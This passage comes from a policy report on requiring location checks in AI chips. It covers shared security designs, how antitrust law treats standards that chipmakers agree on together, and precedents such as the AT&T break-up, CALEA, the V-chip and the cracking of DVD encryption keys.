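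A later deadline would let a start-up build the feature into its next chip instead of reworking the current one. If start-ups made 2% of new compute and got two extra years, coverage of new compute would be about two percentage points lower during that time. The chips they sold would stay in use without the feature for years afterwards, and the start-ups would probably ask for more time. A delay is still safer than a permanent exemption because start-ups would eventually have to stop selling new chips without the feature.

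An open reference design would save each company from starting from scratch. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a free design for a root of trust, the small circuit on which the rest of a chip's security depends. Any chipmaker can copy it to get the secret key and firmware check that remote attestation needs.

A start-up could use Caliptra's key to sign replies to a location check, but Caliptra does not work out where a chip is, so the start-up would still need software and a network of servers to time the replies. It would also have to pay engineers to fit the Caliptra circuit into its chip and a laboratory to test the result. Because Nvidia and three other very large companies founded the project, later versions may suit their products better than a start-up's.

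A separate module could spread the cost even more widely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes such a module, a second processor that would have an open-source, standardised design and could inspect all data going in and out of the AI chip. If one company developed it for $200 million and sold it to both chipmakers in the table, the fixed cost would be about $39.60 per chip for both. The small chipmaker would save nearly $4,000 per chip and the large one 40 cents. Nvidia would therefore have little financial reason to support a shared module, though it might cooperate if the law required it to.

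The module would have to handle an AI chip's traffic without slowing it down, and it might not fit unusual designs such as Cerebras's very large processors. The module's maker would also become a new chokepoint. The proposal suggests the module could block a chip that had not received a firmware update for, say, three months. If that company went bankrupt or stopped sending updates, chips from many companies could stop working.

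If one company owned the best design, requiring it to license its patents to everyone on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms would help smaller chipmakers. Companies in the electronics industry commonly promise such terms, but they often disagree about what is reasonable, and a start-up could run out of money before a court decided. A patent licence also doesn't include the owner's engineers or their experience, which a small company may need more than the patents.

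Rules that specify a result but let companies choose the method would help small companies with unusual chips most, but each company would have to convince officials that its method worked. Nvidia can pay lawyers and engineers to do that, whereas a start-up may have to spend the money before it knows whether officials will accept its design.

Officials could reduce this uncertainty by approving at least one free design in advance and letting companies propose alternatives. A start-up would then have one sure way to comply, and Nvidia could keep its own system if it met the same standard. Combined with a little more time for small companies to comply, this would probably lower the barrier more than an exemption would, and leave far fewer chips ungoverned. The government would have to pay for the design, its maintenance and the engineers who judged the alternatives.

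### Agreeing on a standard without forming a cartel

Chipmakers could also develop a common security standard themselves, but agreements between competitors can break cartel law. Hua and Belfield examine how EU law would treat an agreement on secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer system where programs can run without interference. An AI developer and a chipmaker that work on an enclave together usually don't compete with each other, so authorities tend to welcome the cooperation. If competitors make such an agreement, authorities will probably assess it under the rules for industry standards. A company that breaks EU competition law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

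A voluntary standard that competes with several others rarely causes problems. One agreed by Nvidia and AMD would probably dominate the market, so it would be safest if it met four conditions:

- Members remain free to develop other standards and sell products that do not comply.
- All affected competitors can take part in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is open, with fair rules for voting.
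- Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition, customers share in those benefits, it restricts competition no more than necessary, and some competition remains in the market. Safety can count as a benefit. In 1994 the European Commission accepted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. Hua and Belfield wrote before the Commission revised its guidelines in 2023, but the revision kept broadly the same conditions for standards.

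Chipmakers can achieve less on their own if each stays free to sell chips that don't meet a shared standard. If AMD may leave out the location check whenever customers dislike it, the standard doesn't guarantee that any chips will include it. But if Nvidia and AMD promise each other not to sell chips without the check, they are jointly restricting supply, which EU law treats very seriously. A government can avoid this problem by requiring the result in law and letting companies agree on a voluntary method of achieving it.

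A chip registry could also raise competition concerns, because it would contain some of the details of sales volumes, prices or customers that competitors normally may not exchange. Hua and Belfield recommend giving this kind of monitoring to an independent organisation, which must not pass the details on to the other companies. Such an organisation can also break competition law, as the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand did in the EU by helping a chemicals cartel, although it sold no chemicals.

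American companies have less official guidance. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement. The comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December.

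The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wants guidance on cooperation in AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, also a free-market research group, wants the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research and testing help competition. Joint testing of location checks might qualify for that presumption, but an agreement about which chips to sell would not.

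A 2004 US law already gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must consider the benefits of a standard as well as its harms, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance can be made to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so Nvidia and AMD would still have to be careful.

In autumn 2026 the debate turned to whether AI developers should be allowed to slow down together. Some had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on the companies'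 public statements.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He may look even more closely at an agreement led by Nvidia, because he said in August that the biggest competition risks in AI came from chips, power and construction rather than from model developers (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

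Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI safety agreements but welcomed official guidance. One thought a standards body could address safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

A third expert doubted that American authorities are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected that defence. Chipmakers that agreed not to sell chips without a location check could expect a court to reject a similar safety defence.

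A voluntary technical standard is much easier to defend, because each company can still decide what to sell and when. Before adopting one, a standards body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The engineering association IEEE has obtained such letters about its patent rules. A favorable letter would reassure small chipmakers that cannot afford a long investigation, but it would not prevent customers or competitors from suing.

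## Earlier conflicts between opening a market and keeping control of it

American officials have argued before about whether to open a market to competition when the armed forces or the police depended on it. Those disputes offer some evidence on two common beliefs about AI chips. One is that security agencies usually win disputes with antitrust enforcers. The other is that a government can build controls into a technology only while few companies supply it.

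### How often security concerns have won

*How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, a 2020 study by O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI, examines eleven American antitrust disputes from 1916 to 2015. O'Keefe searched legal and historical writing and some court decisions for cases with substantial discussion of how national security had affected enforcement. For each case, the study records whether the security concern and the antitrust complaint were about the same conduct, whether the government sued or held back, and whether the president took part. It also records whether security and economic considerations conflicted, as they did in seven of the eleven cases, and which prevailed when they did.

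| Case and O'Keefe's date | What security or foreign-policy officials wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific railroad, 1943 | No price-fixing prosecution in wartime | Officials dropped the case |
| International oil cartel, 1952 | Leniency for companies that supplied US allies | A criminal case became a civil one and ended mostly in settlements |
| United Fruit in Guatemala, 1953 | A delay, and later a quick settlement | A modest settlement |
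| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Probably leniency, to avoid angering allies | One American company paid $40,000, and no foreign company faced charges |
| AT&T, 1974 | Keep the company whole | AT&T gave up its local telephone companies |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | Better relations with Britain | President Reagan halted the investigation |
| Defence mergers, 2015 | A Pentagon power to review mergers itself | The Pentagon withdrew its proposal |

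Security prevailed in all four conflicts that O'Keefe dates to 1972 or earlier, but in only one of the three later ones. O'Keefe links the change to the Chicago school of economics, which from the late 1970s persuaded American courts and officials that antitrust law should focus on efficient markets and consumers. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed. If so, the trend could reverse as security worries grow again.

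O'Keefe acknowledges that the sample is very small. If the two economic victories were distributed at random among the seven cases, both would be in the last three about one time in seven. The count also depends on dating the uranium cartel to 1972, when it formed, rather than 1978, when the Justice Department learned of it. Using the later date would leave two victories for each side since the late 1970s.

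The 2015 dispute over defence mergers, one of the cases the economic side won, is also of little help in judging Nvidia's. The Pentagon wanted stricter control of those mergers than the antitrust agencies did, so security officials favoured more competition. That leaves AT&T as the only one of the seven cases in which enforcers opened a market despite a security objection.

The president took part in five of the seven conflicts. In March 1942, for example, Franklin Roosevelt suspended most antitrust cases until the end of the war, after the War and Navy Departments complained that investigations were disrupting production. The White House's view of Nvidia may therefore predict the outcome better than the merits of the Justice Department's case.

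Security officials sometimes prefer opening a market to protecting the dominant company. Standard Oil, an American company, had agreed with the German chemical company I.G. Farben to stay out of each other's markets, and I.G. Farben withheld the knowledge needed to make one kind of synthetic rubber. When Japan cut off natural rubber supplies, the government badly needed more rubber and did not mind how many companies made it. The Justice Department took Standard to court, and a 1942 settlement let anyone who asked use the rubber patents free of charge for the rest of the war.

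### AT&T, from 1949 to 1984

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. It owned local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make it give up Western Electric, so that other manufacturers could compete to supply telephone equipment.

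Judge Harold Greene's August 1982 opinion in a later case, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, recounts how AT&T got help from the Defense Department. In 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked the defence secretary to have the lawsuit suspended until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused. The next attorney general, Herbert Brownell, was more sympathetic. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, Brownell said in June 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

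Soon afterwards Charles Wilson, the new defence secretary, sent Brownell a hand-delivered letter that AT&T had drafted. In it, Wilson warned that separating Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" behind critical defence projects.

The 1956 settlement left AT&T intact but required it to license its patents and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers. The Defense Department had wanted the company kept intact. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the telephone business, had also told the Justice Department that AT&T did not need to give up Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

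The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. By then other companies were trying to sell long-distance calls and telephones, and they complained that AT&T used its local companies to hold them back. A long-distance rival such as MCI could reach its customers only through the local companies' lines, and those companies could charge it more for a connection than they charged AT&T's own long-distance business.

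The AT&T antitrust trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) describes the Defense Department's campaign against a break-up from an Army communications officer's viewpoint. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, wrote to the attorney general in February and told a Senate committee that the lawsuit should be dismissed. He called AT&T's network the most important one serving the country's strategic weapons.

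The department set out its reasons in a paper that June, again with help from AT&T. One company planned the network, set its technical standards and rerouted calls when something failed. The department thought separate companies would have little reason to plan together for emergencies, and that contracts could not make up for this. It predicted that a break-up would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect".

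A task force from several government departments, including Defense and Commerce but not Justice, recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs". Reagan did not stop the case. O'Keefe writes that he sided with the Justice Department, while the Federal Judicial Center says the decision was left to Baxter.

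AT&T settled in January 1982 after Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the lawsuit. It agreed to give up its 22 local companies but kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and it could now enter the computer business. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional companies.

The Defense Department did win a requirement in the settlement that the local companies provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. But it complained that the contact point had no guaranteed staff or money and no clear authority to instruct the companies. Greene called these concerns legitimate and promised to review them when AT&T submitted its plan for the break-up. He paid less attention to the broader plea for dismissal, and Bolling thinks this was partly because of the letter AT&T had drafted in 1953.

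The government then had to do some of the planning that AT&T used to do. It opened a National Coordinating Center in 1984, where company staff worked alongside officials on emergencies. A similar office could pass requests about AI chips to several designers at once, but it would not make an unwilling designer add a location check.

AT&T's history should make officials wary of a security argument that comes largely from the company it protects. The Defense Department had relied on AT&T for so long that it needed the company's help to explain why that reliance was necessary. American agencies could end up in the same position if they came to depend on Nvidia's tracking software and engineers.

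### Qualcomm and Juniper

Broadcom, which now helps Google make its TPUs, tried to buy the mobile-chip designer Qualcomm in 2018 for about $117 billion. Broadcom was then based in Singapore, so the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviewed the bid for security risks. The Treasury Department, which leads the committee, warned that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's long-term research, which could let Chinese companies, above all Huawei, take the lead in 5G mobile networks. President Trump blocked the deal on 12 March.

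Blocking the takeover kept two large chip companies independent, which a competition authority might also have wanted, so security did not override antitrust in this case. But the president did not have to prove in court that customers would be worse off. A similar order could stop a foreign company from buying an American AI chip start-up, but it could not stop Nvidia from buying one.

Security officials supported Qualcomm again the following year, this time against an antitrust order. The FTC had accused Qualcomm of using its patents to harm rival makers of modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. In 2019 the FTC won a court order requiring the company to change its licensing. According to O'Keefe, the Justice Department, which normally enforces the same laws as the FTC, took Qualcomm's side. The department argued that the order would reduce Qualcomm's research spending and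 weaken America's position in 5G. An appeals court mentioned the security concerns when it put the order on hold.

The appeals court overturned the order in 2020, after O'Keefe's study, because it found that Qualcomm's conduct did not break competition law. The security argument had delayed the order but did not decide the case. In both disputes officials wanted to protect Qualcomm's research budget, so they stopped a takeover in 2018 and opposed an order meant to help Qualcomm's rivals in 2019. Concern for Nvidia's research could likewise lead officials to support or oppose competition, depending on the case.

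The most recent dispute was over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, agreed in January 2024. The companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. Together with Cisco, the market leader, they had more than 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal in January 2025 but settled that June, less than two weeks before the trial.

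The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes how HPE won over the government. The antitrust division's lawyers wanted the merged company to sell Juniper's wireless business for offices and campuses. HPE refused and went to more senior officials. One of its lobbyists met the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official on the same day in May, and HPE executives spoke to a National Security Agency official.

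HPE argued that a larger American company would serve national security. Gail Slater, then head of the antitrust division, rejected this argument and, in a speech that September, cited it as an example of "fearmongering" about foreign threats (PYMNTS's *Slater Warns Monopolies Endanger US Security* (2025)). The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, told the court that the merger would leave fewer companies supplying the country's networking technology.

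Senior Justice Department officials accepted much less than the antitrust lawyers had asked for. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business aimed mainly at small companies, and to license some of Juniper's software. Two of Slater's deputies lost their jobs the next month. In March 2026 Judge Casey Pitts said the concessions were so small that their purpose might have been to "create the appearance" of a real remedy (Cooney (2026), in *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*).

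The judge nevertheless approved the settlement in August. By law he could decide only whether the settlement was in the public interest, not whether the merger was legal. His main reasons were that the government might have lost at trial because HPE and Juniper had fairly low market shares, that a competitor might be able to use the assets HPE was giving up, and that the government could drop the case entirely if he refused. None of these reasons concerned national security. He also found that HPE had failed to disclose its lobbyist's contacts as the law required, but the law was unclear about the consequences, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

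It is hard to say how much the security argument mattered, because HPE had also hired well-connected lobbyists and offered to promise more than $70 billion of investment in the United States, and the case had weaknesses from the start. But HPE did get a hearing from the CIA and the Pentagon over office wireless equipment, so Nvidia should easily get one over AI chips.

### Building controls into products from many companies

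One might have expected the break-up of AT&T to make wiretapping much harder, since police would have to deal with more companies. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps on their networks.

The break-up was only part of the reason for the law. Call forwarding, mobile phones and digital switches were making it harder to intercept calls, and an undivided AT&T would have adopted those technologies too. Most towns still had only one local telephone company after 1984, so police knew whom to ask for an ordinary wiretap. But the FBI now also had to persuade mobile operators, rival long-distance carriers and new equipment makers, and could no longer settle technical questions with AT&T alone.

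CALEA applied to every telephone company, including small rural ones, but it did not let the FBI dictate how they designed their networks. A company could meet its obligations by following an industry standard, and equipment makers had to supply the necessary functions at a reasonable price. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment installed before 1995, which the telephone industry complained was far too little. Companies generally had to cover the cost for newer equipment themselves, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable.

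Most companies complied with the wiretap law, but years after the original deadline of October 1998. The industry published its standard less than a year before that deadline, and the FBI said it left out functions that investigators needed. The FCC moved the deadline for the basic functions to June 2000, and after a court challenge the companies had until 2002 to add the FBI's extra ones. When the FCC extended the law to broadband and internet telephone services, small companies could hire a specialist to handle wiretaps instead of building their own systems.

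CALEA shows that a binding law can put a control into the networks of many companies. But those companies bought their equipment from far fewer suppliers, two of which, Lucent and Nortel, had made most of the country's local telephone switches. The FBI spent much of the $500 million on software licences from the switch makers, whose customers could then install the software, so it did not have to pay for a separate design at every rural telephone company. AI chip designers would not get a location check from TSMC in the same way, because each writes its own firmware, but a shared security module could supply the check to many of them.

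The V-chip was a much simpler requirement. It lets parents block television programmes according to a rating sent with the broadcast. The US Congress required it in 1996, and the FCC's rules covered every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more. Manufacturers had to include it in half of their models by July 1999 and in all of them by January 2000.

Manufacturers complied with the V-chip rule even though many companies, most of them foreign, made televisions for the American market. The feature cost little to add because the sets covered by the rule already had to contain a circuit for closed captions, and the ratings travelled in the same hidden part of the signal as the captions. Every manufacturer faced the same rule, so none could win customers by leaving the V-chip out.

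Nearly every new television had the blocking feature, but owners had to switch it on and choose what to block. In a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, only about one parent in six said they had ever tried it. A location check on AI chips would have to work even if the owner had no interest in it, so officials would need to know how many chips were responding as well as how many were able to.

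The FCC tried to require another feature, the broadcast flag, without a specific law from Congress. The flag was a marker in a digital television signal that triggered limits on copying and sharing over the internet. A rule adopted in 2003 would have required makers of televisions, recorders and computer tuner cards, from July 2005, to build equipment that applied those limits.

Companies had already begun to prepare for the rule, and the FCC had approved 13 technologies for protecting flagged programmes, which left manufacturers some choice. But libraries and consumer groups sued, and in May 2005 a federal appeals court struck down the rule. The court held that the FCC could regulate the broadcast but not what a device did with a programme after receiving it, and Congress never gave the FCC that authority.

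The FCC lost in court over the broadcast flag because that rule lacked the clear legal basis that the V-chip rule had. The number of manufacturers did not affect the outcome. The Commerce Department could lose in the same way if it used its general powers to require location checks in AI chips sold in the United States.

### Controls that somebody wants to defeat

The V-chip and CALEA worked within the United States, where the FCC could keep a television off the market and the government could take a telephone company to court. Neither faced much resistance from the people who had the equipment. A parent who disliked the V-chip could ignore it, and a criminal whose calls the police were intercepting did not own the telephone switch. A smuggler, by contrast, has the AI chip, earns money by defeating its location check and may be in a country that protects smugglers.

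Wiretapping systems have since attracted foreign governments. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers working for China had broken into several American telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information about court-ordered surveillance. The break-ins showed that a control required of many companies gives a foreign government many places to attack, although these hackers were after information and weren't trying to stop the wiretaps.

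DVDs are a closer comparison for tampering, although the control came from a private licence rather than a law. Film studios and electronics companies encrypted the discs, and each maker of DVD players received secret keys to unlock them. In 1999 hackers found a key that one software company, Xing, had failed to hide properly. The encryption was also weak, so people soon worked out many of the other manufacturers' keys. Anyone could then copy discs with free software.

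More licensed manufacturers meant more chances that one would be careless, and because the encryption was weak, one company's mistake harmed them all. AI chips could avoid the worst of this if each had its own key, because a smuggler who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. A chipmaker that kept copies of all its keys on a poorly protected server could still expose every chip it had made, so inspectors would have to check how even the smallest start-ups stored their keys.
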